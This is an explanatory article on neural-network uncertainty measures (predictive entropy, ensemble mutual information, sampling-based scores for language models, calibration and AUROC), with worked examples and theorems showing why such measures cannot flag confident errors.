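# Entropy, Mutual Information and Sampling as Measures of Neural Network Uncertainty, and Why They Miss Confident Errors

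## What do entropy, mutual information and sampling measure?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which training tunes until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Neural networks label photographs, help to read medical scans and write text, and some of their answers are wrong. Uncertainty estimation, a part of machine learning, tries to give each answer a number that is high when the answer is likely to be wrong, so that people can discard or check doubtful answers. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) listed unreliable uncertainty estimates and frequent overconfidence among the main reasons deep networks had found only limited use in safety-critical work.

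Several measures of a neural network's uncertainty are in common use. One is the entropy of the probabilities that a network gives to the possible answers. Another, mutual information, compares several networks for the same task and rises when their predictions disagree. With language models, people often ask the same question many times and see how much the answers vary. All of these measures are calculated from the models' outputs, without using the right answer, so they can miss a confident error, meaning a wrong answer to which the model gives high probability.

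### From raw scores to entropy

A classifier is a network that picks one class from a fixed list. For each input, its last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit, written $z_c$ for class $c$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and bird become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. This list of probabilities is the predictive distribution. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, here "cat". *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) takes that probability as the network's confidence.

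The softmax does not guarantee that a confidence of 0.665 means a 66.5 per cent chance of being right. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 leaves the answer as "cat" but raises the confidence to 0.867. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, warn that people often misread softmax outputs as the chance of being right. They sketch a two-class problem in which a network has fitted a curve to training data from one region and then receives a point far outside it. The extrapolated curve gives that point a probability of 1 of belonging to the first class.

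Confidence uses only the top probability. Predictive entropy, the Shannon entropy of the predictive distribution, uses all of them:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when one class has all the probability. It is largest when all $C$ classes are equally likely, when it equals $\log C$ (0.693 for two classes and 1.099 for three). The cat-dog-bird prediction has an entropy of 0.832 nats before the doubling and 0.441 after.

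One can read the formula as average surprise. The surprise of an outcome with probability $p_c$ is $-\log p_c$, and entropy averages this over the classes, weighted by the network's own probabilities. Entropy is therefore the surprise one should expect *if the network's probabilities are correct*, and no calculation on $p$ alone can show whether they are.

### How to obtain several networks

Two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data, will not be identical. Gawlikowski and colleagues attribute the differences to random starting weights, the random order of training examples, and the random disturbances that many training procedures add on purpose. Training therefore produces different final weights, and the networks' predictions for a single input can differ considerably. Parameter sampling uses this variation by obtaining several networks for one task and comparing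 their predictions.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, do this in the most direct way. They start from $M$ copies of one architecture (five by default) and give each copy its own random starting weights. They then train every copy separately on the whole training set, in its own shuffled order. The loss that training reduces is typically cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. An optional extra step adds slightly perturbed inputs to the training data, chosen to raise the loss, which smooths the predictions. For a new input, all $M$ networks run and the ensemble's prediction is the average of their probabilities:

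$$\bar p_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_c^{(m)}$$

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues chose to train every network in a deep ensemble on the whole dataset. An older method, bagging, trains each network on a random resample, which contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples, and they found that it made their results worse. The members of a deep ensemble therefore differ mostly because of their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. An ensemble of $M$ networks takes $M$ times as much computation to train and run as a single network, and $M$ times as much memory.

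Gal and Ghahramani's method, Monte Carlo dropout, needs only one trained network. Dropout is a standard way to reduce overfitting. During training, it sets a random selection of the network's internal units to zero for each example, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on. They feed the same input through the network $T$ times, with a new random selection of units set to zero each time, so each pass is in effect a prediction from a slightly different network. The average of the $T$ results is the prediction, and their spread is the basis for an uncertainty estimate.

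The word "Bayesian" in the paper's title refers to a justification for this. Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution over the possible weights and updates it on the training data to get the posterior, which gives each setting of the weights a plausibility. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for neural networks. Gal and Ghahramani prove that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a probability model over functions, so each dropout pass counts as a draw from an approximate posterior. Other approximations also yield sampled networks.

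In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) use a network that steers a car in a simulator by choosing among 200 steering angles, a quarter of a degree apart. They ran 128 dropout passes for every camera image. The result was a table with 128 rows and 200 columns, where each row was a full predictive distribution. An ordinary desktop computer kept up with the simulator's six images a second.

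How to produce such a table and how to summarise it are separate decisions. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) is a survey built on this separation between the method that generates a set of predictions and the measure that summarises it. Any method that yields several predictions can generally be combined with any measure that takes several predictions as input.

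### Mutual information

The simplest summary is the entropy of the averaged prediction, $H(\bar p)$. But averaging throws information away. An average of 50-50 can come from networks that all gave 50-50, or from networks that flatly contradict one another. To tell these cases apart one also needs the expected entropy, which is the average of the individual networks' entropies. The difference between the two is the mutual information:

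$$I = \underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{entropy of the average}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\!\left(p^{(m)}\right)}_{\text{expected entropy}}$$

The formula came into use as an uncertainty score through active learning, in which a program chooses the unlabelled examples that a human should label next. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) aims to choose the example whose label would, on average, most reduce the entropy of the posterior over the model's parameters. This is very hard to calculate directly, because a model can have a huge number of parameters, or infinitely many, and every possible label of every candidate example would require a new posterior.

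Houlsby and colleagues avoided this problem by noticing that the expected reduction is the mutual information between the unknown label and the parameters. Mutual information is symmetric, so the label would reveal as much about the parameters as they would about the label. The same quantity can therefore be computed from entropies of the label, each of which involves just two probabilities in a two-class problem. This gives the formula above, with an average over the posterior in place of the average over $M$ networks. They named the criterion Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. It selects inputs where the averaged prediction is uncertain but the individual parameter settings give confident predictions.

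Five networks and two classes are enough to see it work.

| Predictions of the five networks | Average | Entropy of the average | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five give (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Three give (0.99, 0.01), two give (0.01, 0.99) | (0.598, 0.402) | 0.674 | 0.056 | 0.618 |
| Three give (0.51, 0.49), two give (0.49, 0.51) | (0.502, 0.498) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.0002 |

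The entropy of the average hardly changes from row to row and stays close to its maximum, but the mutual information varies sharply. When all five networks give 50-50, their predictions are identical, so the mutual information is zero. With the 0.99s and 0.01s, each network is nearly certain by itself (its entropy is 0.056 nats), and almost all the entropy of the average comes from the differences between the networks. The last row has the same three-to-two split, but every prediction is near 50-50, so the mutual information is close to zero.

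There is an equivalent way to write the quantity which will matter later:

$$I = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p^{(m)} \,\|\, \bar p\right), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how poorly a distribution $p$ describes a distribution $q$. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. In the second row of the table, the three majority networks each have a divergence of 0.462 nats from the average, and the other two each have 0.851. The mean is again 0.618, so mutual information is the mean divergence of the networks from their average. It is zero when all the networks give the same distribution, even if that distribution is wrong.

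### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The two parts of the formula are customarily interpreted as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or ambiguity in the true answer itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. Gawlikowski and colleagues illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with a sensor that records only temperature. A city and a forest may give the same reading, and then no network, however well trained, can tell which one produced it. Their example of epistemic uncertainty is a classifier trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a bird. More data or a better model can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but aleatoric uncertainty remains unless one changes what the sensor records.

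*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) calls the entropy of the averaged prediction the total uncertainty, the expected entropy its aleatoric part, and the mutual information its epistemic part. The reasoning is that when the weights are fixed, any uncertainty left in the prediction cannot come from doubt about the weights, so it must be noise in the answer. The extra uncertainty that appears when the weights vary is doubt about the weights, which more data would reduce.

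They tested the idea on small synthetic problems, where the truth is known. One used 750 points from a noisy sine curve, dense at the edges and centre and sparse in between, with noise that varied in strength along the curve. Mutual information was high where the points were sparse, which is where new data would help most. Total entropy did not single out those regions. In a second simulation, with more complicated dynamics, mutual information peaked in a corner where the system was hard to learn, not in the corner with the least data. That is sensible, but it means mutual information depends on more than the number of nearby examples.

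*Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) illustrates the same distinction geometrically. With three classes, every possible predictive distribution is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty in one class. The predictions of several networks for one input form a cloud of points. If the networks have learned that the input is ambiguous, the points cluster tightly in the middle. If the input is unlike anything in the training data, the points should ideally scatter over the triangle. The average can be the same central point in both cases, so entropy alone cannot identify the source of the uncertainty, and the spread of the cloud is also needed. Malinin and Gales treat mismatch between training and test data as a third kind of uncertainty, called distributional uncertainty, which the usual Bayesian account includes in epistemic uncertainty.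 They also point out that it is hard to guarantee that the points will scatter for networks with tens of millions of parameters.

All this is about what the measures are meant to stand for. The thing itself can be written down if one imagines having the true distribution of answers for an input, $p^*$. The cross-entropy loss that a prediction $p$ will then suffer on average is

$$-\sum_c p^*_c \log p_c = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)$$

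The first term is the randomness of the answer, which no model can remove. The second, called epistemic error, is the model's own shortfall. It is zero only when $p = p^*$, which agrees with the standard result, cited by Guo and colleagues, that the expected loss is lowest when the model recovers the true distribution. For a fair coin, a network that gives (0.5, 0.5) has an entropy of 0.693 and an epistemic error of zero.

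Expected entropy is used as a substitute for the first term and mutual information for the second. Both are computed without $p^*$, which is unavailable at prediction time, so mutual information measures how far the networks are from one another instead of how far they are from the truth. Gillis and Trappenberg call the division into two terms a modelling convention, and it has drawn other objections.

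### Sampling answers

Output sampling uses a single model. One fixes the input, samples $n$ answers from the model according to its probabilities, and measures how much they vary. Sampling is unnecessary for an image classifier, because the softmax output already gives the probability of every class. A language model, by contrast, writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a softmax distribution over the whole vocabulary, given the text so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible answers of ten tokens. A program can compute the probability of any one answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but it cannot sum the entropy formula over all of them, so people measure the variation among ten or twenty sampled answers instead.

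One can estimate the entropy from the counts by putting the observed frequencies into the formula in place of the probabilities. A cruder score is the variation ratio, which is 1 minus the share of the most common answer. If seven of ten answers agree, it is 0.3. For free text, differently worded answers with the same meaning must be grouped before counting. The variation depends on the sampler's settings as well as on the model. Many systems divide the logits by a "temperature" before the softmax. A temperature of one half doubles the logits, which made the same network look much more certain in the cat-dog-bird example.

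Small samples also give rough estimates. For a network in the table that gives (0.99, 0.01), ten draws are all identical about 90 per cent of the time, and the estimated entropy is then zero, while the true value is 0.056. That error is harmless here. The more serious limitation is that all the draws come from one network. Its answers look settled, but if one of the five networks is chosen at random before every draw, the answers to the same input split roughly 60 to 40. Output sampling from one model estimates the entropy of that model's distribution and cannot measure disagreement with networks that nobody trained.

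Uncertainty measures that use probability distributions overlap with those that use sampling, though the two are commonly treated as separate categories. Mutual information is a function of distributions, but it can be estimated only from several sampled networks. Output sampling produces only answers, which are then used to estimate the entropy of a distribution. Depeweg and colleagues combine both kinds of sampling by drawing many outputs from each of several sampled sets of weights. They then take the entropy of all the outputs together and subtract the average entropy of the outputs from each set.

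Michelmore and colleagues compute the variation ratio from dropout passes. Each pass counts as one vote for its top class, so the score looks like output sampling but reflects differences between networks. Votes are coarser than distributions. In the table, the networks at 0.99 and the networks at 0.51 both split three to two, so both sets have a variation ratio of 0.4, but their mutual information is 0.618 and 0.0002 respectively. For any such score, it is more useful to ask whether the weights varied between samples or only the draw did.

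### How to grade an uncertainty score

We can only tell whether an uncertainty score is any good by testing it on inputs with known answers. The two common ways of grading a score measure different qualities.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy over many predictions. Guo and colleagues give the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8: if the network is calibrated, 80 of them should be right. Formally, among all predictions with confidence $q$, a share $q$ should be correct, for every $q$ between 0 and 1. Overconfidence is the failure in which the share falls below $q$. Since no finite test set has enough predictions at every exact value, one groups them into bins of similar confidence, $B_1$ to $B_K$, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted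 by the number of predictions in the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_k) - \mathrm{conf}(B_k)\bigr|$$

An ECE of zero means perfect calibration, but a perfectly calibrated classifier can still make confident errors. Of 1,000 answers at a confidence of 0.99, it gets about ten wrong, and ECE does not identify which ten.

The other grade is for ranking. If errors tend to receive higher uncertainty than correct answers, a user can set a threshold and send everything above it to a human. Michelmore and colleagues tested this on 200 camera images. They marked by hand whether each predicted steering angle would keep the car on the road, then recorded the fractions of unsafe and safe predictions that lay above each threshold. Plotting the first fraction against the second gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The area under this curve,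 the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1. Researchers use the same calculation for out-of-distribution inputs, such as the bird among cats and dogs, with unfamiliar inputs in place of errors and familiar ones in place of correct answers.

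A score can do very well on one of these and badly on the other. Suppose a two-class classifier makes ten predictions. Six are right, with a confidence of 0.99 each, and four are wrong, with a confidence of 0.95 each. Every error has a lower confidence than every correct answer, so using 1 minus the confidence as the uncertainty score gives a perfect AUROC of 1. Yet the average confidence is 0.974 and the accuracy is 0.6. With ten equal bins, all ten predictions fall into the top one and the ECE is 0.374. (With twenty bins it is 0.386, an example of the sensitivity to bin size that Gillis and Trappenberg warn about.) The confidences are therefore misleading as probabilities of being right, although a threshold at 0.97 would catch every error.

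Now suppose the classifier gives all ten predictions a confidence of 0.6, and again six are right. The ECE is zero, but the AUROC is 0.5 because the right predictions score no higher than the wrong ones.

Recalibration also affects the two grades differently. Temperature scaling, the usual correction for a miscalibrated network, divides all logits by one number chosen on held-out data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this leaves classification accuracy unchanged, since the largest logit remains the largest. With two classes, it also leaves the inputs in the same order of confidence. The ECE can then fall substantially while the AUROC stays the same, and any error that ranked among the network's most confident answers keeps its rank.

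## Why do these measures miss confident errors?

Suppose we train five networks to tell cats from dogs and show each one a photograph of a dog. Each network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and "dog" 0.01. The averaged prediction is the same, with an entropy of 0.056 nats. The mutual information is zero because the networks' predictions are identical. Ten answers sampled from any one of them will usually all be "cat".

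Now suppose that another photograph really does show a cat, and that the networks give it exactly the same probabilities.

| | The photograph shows a cat | The photograph shows a dog |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that ten sampled answers are all alike | 90% | 90% |
| Log loss | 0.01 | 4.6 |

Only the last row, the log loss, differs. It is the cross-entropy loss for a single photograph, and calculating it requires knowing what the photograph shows. The other three rows are functions of the networks' outputs, which depend on the photograph and the weights. Two inputs with the same outputs must therefore get the same score, even if the favoured answer is right for one and wrong for the other. No threshold on that score, or on any other function of the same outputs, can separate them.

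Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* that most uncertainty methods for large language models (LLMs) sort answers into groups without labels and then measure how tightly the answers cluster. A tight cluster shows that the model is consistent, but it can be consistently wrong. They exclude ensembles from this claim because an ensemble compares separately trained models instead of several answers from one model. The cats and dogs example shows that ensembles have the same problem, since computing their disagreement doesn't use the label either.

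When a network confidently labels a dog as a cat, a low uncertainty score accurately reflects its confidence, so one could argue that the fault lies with the network and not the measure. Chen and colleagues accept the distinction between confidence and correctness but think it is useless for safety, where the purpose of a score is to separate right outputs from wrong ones. They add that researchers already judge these scores by AUROC, which they compute against correct answers. I think the argument is right about what the scores measure, but it also implies that they are not enough for someone who wants a warning of errors.

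### What more samples can add

Mutual information might seem to offer a second line of defence when entropy is low. It cannot, because it equals the entropy of the average minus the expected entropy, which is never negative:

$$I \;\le\; H(\bar p)$$

If the averaged prediction is (0.99, 0.01), the mutual information is at most 0.056, however the individual networks arrive at that average. It reaches that maximum only if 99% of the networks are completely certain of "cat" and the other 1% are completely certain of "dog". The maximum is a little higher with more classes, because the leftover probability can spread over many of them, but it is still only 0.125 with 1,000 classes. These limits apply whether or not the averaged prediction is correct, so a confident error also has low mutual information.

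Training more networks can help only if some of them give a different answer. Adding a hundred networks that also give (0.99, 0.01) leaves the mutual information at zero. Adding one network that gives "dog" 0.99 to the original five lowers the average for "cat" to 0.827 and raises the mutual information to 0.405. A larger ensemble is more likely to include such a network, provided the training procedure can produce one. If one in twenty of the networks it could produce would answer "dog", an ensemble of five has a 23 per cent chance of including at least one, and an ensemble of fifty has a 92 per cent chance.

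Drawing more answers from a single network helps even less. A thousand draws will contain about ten "dogs", and the estimated entropy will settle near 0.056. The extra draws estimate the network's own entropy more accurately, but that entropy would be the same for the photograph of a real cat.

A formal version of this limit comes from Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*. They split the expected loss into three parts:

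$$\text{expected loss} = \text{noise} + \text{bias} + \text{variance}$$

Noise is the randomness of the true answer. Variance and bias are defined over all the networks that repeated training could produce with fresh data and fresh random settings. Variance is the spread of their predictions around a central prediction, and bias is the divergence of that central prediction from the true distribution. Comparing sampled networks can at best estimate the variance, not the bias, because calculating the bias requires the true distribution. If every possible network gave the dog photograph (0.99, 0.01), the noise and variance would be zero, and the whole loss of 4.6 nats would be bias.

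Jiménez and colleagues show the effect with a deep ensemble that predicts a number instead of a class, so variance replaces entropy. The true curve swings rapidly on the left, with almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. The ensemble failed to learn the swings. Its predictions there were plainly wrong, yet its epistemic estimate stayed low and its noise estimate was too high. A user reading the two estimates would have wrongly concluded that the data were noisy there and that more training would not help.

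### Overconfidence and the errors of a calibrated model

It is tempting to blame all this on overconfidence. If networks only stated honest probabilities, surely a confidence of 0.99 would be safe?

A calibrated classifier is still wrong on about 100 of every 10,000 answers it gives with 0.99 confidence. An overconfident classifier that is right only 90 per cent of the time at that confidence is wrong on about 1,000. Recalibration would lower its confidence on all 10,000 answers to 0.90, so the 1,000 wrong answers would no longer look nearly certain, but they would still be wrong. Recalibration can remove overconfidence because overconfidence is a property of a group of predictions. A confident error is a single wrong answer, and even a classifier with no overconfidence makes such errors at the rate its confidence implies.

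Part of the trouble is that people often misread calibrated scores. A calibrated score is the average of the true probabilities over all the inputs that receive that score, and *Beyond calibration* (2022) warns against taking it for the true probability of the answer for a particular input. The average can hide large differences between inputs. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 photographs a confidence of 0.8. Half of them are sharp, and it is always right about those. The other half are blurred, and it is right about 60 per cent of them. It gets 800 right overall, so it is perfectly calibrated, but 0.8 is too low for the sharp photographs and too high for the blurred ones.

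*Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) discusses the same problem in language models. The calibration error can be zero because inputs that are more likely to be correct than the stated confidence offset inputs that are less likely to be. The resulting loss is called grouping loss. It could in principle be reduced by scoring the blurred photographs differently from the rest, but that requires information about the photographs that the score of 0.8 does not contain.

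### Why low entropy usually goes with a right answer

Entropy is clearly useful for finding errors. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) describes entropy and the other scores that need only one run of a network as difficult to beat at finding misclassified inputs. The argument so far may wrongly imply otherwise, because entropy could not help find errors if it were the same for true and false answers.

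Training lowers the average loss, and a network with a low average loss must usually give the right class a high probability, so it cannot be confidently wrong very often. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) turns this into theorems for questions with exactly one right answer. For such questions the true distribution $p^*$ puts all its probability on that answer, so its entropy is zero and the epistemic error $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p)$ is the log loss, $-\log p(\text{right answer})$.

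Their result for high entropy holds without exception. If the entropy of a prediction is at least $\delta$, the prediction cannot be very concentrated, so there is a largest probability $\alpha$ that any class can have. The right answer is one of the classes. Its probability is therefore at most $\alpha$, and

$$H(p) \ge \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{epistemic error} \ge -\log \alpha$$

To find $\alpha$, one gives it to a single class and spreads the rest evenly over the other $K-1$ classes, which makes the entropy as high as it can be for that $\alpha$. One then solves

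$$-\alpha\log\alpha-(1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{K-1}=\delta$$

With two classes, an entropy of 0.5 gives an $\alpha$ of 0.8 and guarantees an epistemic error of at least 0.22 nats. With 1,000 classes, the same entropy allows a top probability of about 0.954, and the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.047 nats. An answer can be correct even when the epistemic error is large. For example, a network that gives a cat photograph a probability of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for the other class answers correctly, with an epistemic error of 0.51 nats.

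Low entropy is the case that matters for confident errors, and here no such guarantee is possible. The dog photograph is a counterexample. What Tomov and colleagues can do is limit how often such cases occur. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest top probability that a prediction with entropy of at most $\delta$ can have. For any $\delta$ up to $\log 2$, one finds it by solving $-\gamma\log\gamma-(1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma)=\delta$ for a $\gamma$ between one half and one. If $\bar L$ is the model's average loss, then

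$$\Pr\bigl(\text{epistemic error}\le-\log\gamma \,\bigm|\, H(p)\le\delta\bigr)\;\ge\;1-\frac{\bar L}{-\log(1-\gamma)\,\Pr(H(p)\le\delta)}$$

An entropy threshold of 0.325 makes $\gamma$ equal to 0.9, so every prediction below the threshold gives its favoured answer a probability of at least 0.9. The loss is at most 0.105 if that answer is right, but at least 2.303 if it is wrong, because the right answer then has a probability of at most 0.1.

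Confident errors therefore have a high loss, so a model with a low average loss can make few of them. If the average loss is 0.1, at most 0.1/2.303 of all predictions, or 4.3 per cent, can be confident errors. If 80 per cent of predictions fall below the threshold, at most 4.3/80 of these, or about 5.4 per cent, are confident errors. In the rest, at least about 95 per cent, the right answer has a probability of 0.9 or more.

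With an average loss of 1.0, the same calculation guarantees only about 46 per cent, and at 1.84 or above it guarantees nothing. These are worst cases, in which all of the loss comes from confident errors, so the true share of safe predictions may be much higher. The proof also gives a slightly tighter bound by first subtracting the loss that the high-entropy predictions must incur. With two classes, this raises the 95 per cent figure by about one percentage point.

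The bound can also be nearly exact. A classifier whose predictions are all (0.99, 0.01) or (0.01, 0.99) has an average loss of 0.056 if it is calibrated. The bound then guarantees that at least 98.8 per cent of its predictions are safe, and the actual figure is 99 per cent. If the classifier is right only 90 per cent of the time, its average loss is 0.47 and the guarantee falls to 89.8 per cent. The entropy of every prediction is 0.056 in both cases.

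These two classifiers differ in their average loss, $\bar L$, and measuring it requires labelled examples. The theorem's assurance that low entropy is safe therefore comes from the labels, and it applies to inputs like those used to measure the loss. If the average loss in use rises from 0.1 to 1.0 while 80 per cent of predictions stay below the threshold, the guarantee drops from 95 to 46 per cent without any change in the entropy scores.

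Much of this also holds for mutual information. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the average, so when it is high, entropy is high too, and the guarantee for high entropy applies to the averaged prediction. For low mutual information, Tomov and colleagues must also assume that the individual networks are accurate on average. Accurate networks give the right answer a probability near 1, so their entropies are near zero and the mutual information is close to the entropy of the average. The average loss of the averaged prediction is also no higher than the average loss of the networks, so the bound for low entropy applies here too. Without that assumption, mutual information can be low and the error large even when entropy is high, as when five networks all assign 50% to each of two answers.

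All these guarantees concern frequencies, and a score can do well on them while missing a persistent set of errors. For example, a language model might give 1,000 answers. For 600 questions, every sampled answer agrees, so the entropy is zero, but 60 of these answers are wrong. For the other 400, the samples vary and 360 answers are wrong, but the amount of variation is unrelated to which ones are wrong. The AUROC is 0.89, which most people would call good. But if a user accepts only the answers with zero entropy, the lowest possible value, 10 per cent of them are still wrong. No threshold can lower that rate, because the 60 wrong answers have the same score as the 540 right ones.

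Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They tested four small language models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using semantic entropy, which is computed over groups of sampled answers that share a meaning. On general-knowledge questions, its AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.88. Qwen3 4B scored 0.84, yet many of its answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of almost exactly zero. With another model on biomedical questions, entropy-based scores could not bring the error rate among accepted answers down to 15 per cent unless the system refused nearly every question. Chen and colleagues likewise explain that average scores look good because easy cases dominate them.

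Entropy can still carry some information about errors when a model is confident, because real predictions are rarely identical. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers to which two language models gave a probability of at least 0.95. Agreement among ten samples separated right answers from wrong ones hardly better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.516. The entropy of the models' token probabilities did better, at 0.686 and 0.732. An answer given a probability of 0.96 is perhaps a little more likely to be wrong than one given 0.99, and ten samples are too few to show the difference. But even with an AUROC of 0.732, a randomly chosen confident error has lower entropy than a randomly chosen right answer about a quarter of the time.

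### When several answers can be right

The theorems above apply only to questions with one right answer, but many questions have several. Tomov and colleagues give the example of which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, where metformin, sulfonylureas and others are all plausible, though not equally likely. The true distribution $p^*$ is then spread over several answers, so its entropy is greater than zero.

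This means that high entropy no longer guarantees a large epistemic error. A prediction of (0.5, 0.5) has an epistemic error of 0.693 nats whenever exactly one of two answers is right, but if the true distribution can be anything, the error can range from zero, for a fair coin, to 0.693. Low entropy also becomes harder to interpret. A network that predicts (0.99, 0.01) for a fair coin has an epistemic error of 1.61 nats, although neither heads nor tails is a wrong answer. Good training won't necessarily produce confident predictions here either, because the ideal prediction for a fair coin is 50-50.

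Tomov and colleagues prove that no better formula will solve this. Take any prediction $p$ over $K$ possible answers, and any function $f(p)$ that someone might propose as a measure of epistemic error. There are always two possible true distributions, $p^*_1$ and $p^*_2$, with

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*_1\,\|\,p)=0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p^*_2\,\|\,p)\ge\log K$$

To prove this, we set $p^*_1 = p$, which makes the prediction perfect. We then let $p^*_2$ put all its probability on the answer that is least likely under $p$. That answer has probability at most $1/K$ under $p$, because the smallest of $K$ probabilities cannot exceed their average, so the divergence is at least $\log K$. The value of $f(p)$ is the same in both cases because $p$ is the same. For the prediction (0.99, 0.01), the epistemic error is zero under $p^*_1$ and 4.6 nats under $p^*_2$.

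Comparing networks has the same problem. The five nearly certain networks described earlier split three to two, with an average prediction of (0.598, 0.402) and a mutual information of 0.618. If only one answer is right, that high value correctly indicates a substantial error. But if the true distribution is (0.6, 0.4), the average prediction is almost perfect. In the extreme case, each network puts all its probability on a different answer and the true distribution is uniform. The mutual information is then at its maximum, $\log K$, even though the epistemic error of the average is zero.

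With a truth of (0.6, 0.4), each of the five networks is off by more than one nat, and only their average is right. Mutual information therefore does detect a real problem with the individual networks, but it does not help a user who acts on the averaged prediction and wants to know whether to trust it.

Ambiguity can raise or lower a language model's uncertainty scores. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that right answers received higher uncertainty scores when a question had several valid answers than when it had only one, so their scores overlapped more with those of wrong answers. When a question was underspecified, the models often settled on one interpretation and answered consistently, and their uncertainty scores were lower than for wrong answers. Tomov and colleagues tested their theory on questions with known answer distributions and found that the usual scores ranked epistemic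 error only slightly better than chance.

The difficulty is not ambiguity as such. As Tomov and colleagues point out, if one knew that the true distribution was uniform, one could calculate the epistemic error exactly:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)=-\log K-\frac{1}{K}\sum_y\log p(y)$$

Low entropy would then be the warning sign, whereas for questions with one right answer the warning sign is high entropy. Someone who does not know which kind of question the model is answering cannot tell which rule to apply.

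## Why are networks confident when they are wrong?

With two classes, the softmax gives a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-g})$, where $g$ is the gap between the larger logit and the smaller one. A gap of about 4.6 gives a confidence of 0.99. To explain a confident error, we have to explain why a network produces a gap this large for an input it gets wrong. There are several mechanisms, some of which follow from theorems, while the evidence for others is experimental or still thin.

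### Training keeps widening the gaps

If a network classifies a training example correctly with a gap of $g$, its cross-entropy loss on that example is $\log(1+e^{-g})$, which shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss long after the answer is right. If the network classifies every training example correctly, doubling all its logits widens every gap and lowers the loss on every example without changing any answer. This holds for any number of classes.

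The network gets some new inputs wrong. Suppose it produces the same gap $g$ for every test input and classifies 90 per cent of them correctly. Its average test loss is then $0.9\log(1+e^{-g})+0.1\log(1+e^{g})$.

| Gap | Confidence | Loss on a correct training example | Average test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.418 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.800 |

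The test loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, where confidence matches accuracy. The training loss keeps falling as the gap widens further, and the network becomes more confident in both right and wrong answers.

In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network of a 1990s design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The 5-layer network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy. In another training run with a 110-layer network, the test loss began to rise while the test error was still falling, from 29 to 27 per cent, so the network's probability estimates were getting worse even as it classified more images correctly.

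Guo and colleagues also varied the design and found that ECE rose with depth and width. It fell with stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, and kept falling even after the penalty became too strong for the best accuracy. These results fit the algebra, since bigger networks fit their training sets more easily and smaller weights tend to give smaller logits. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, was also associated with worse calibration, though they found it hard to say why. They did not claim to have shown causation for any of these effects.

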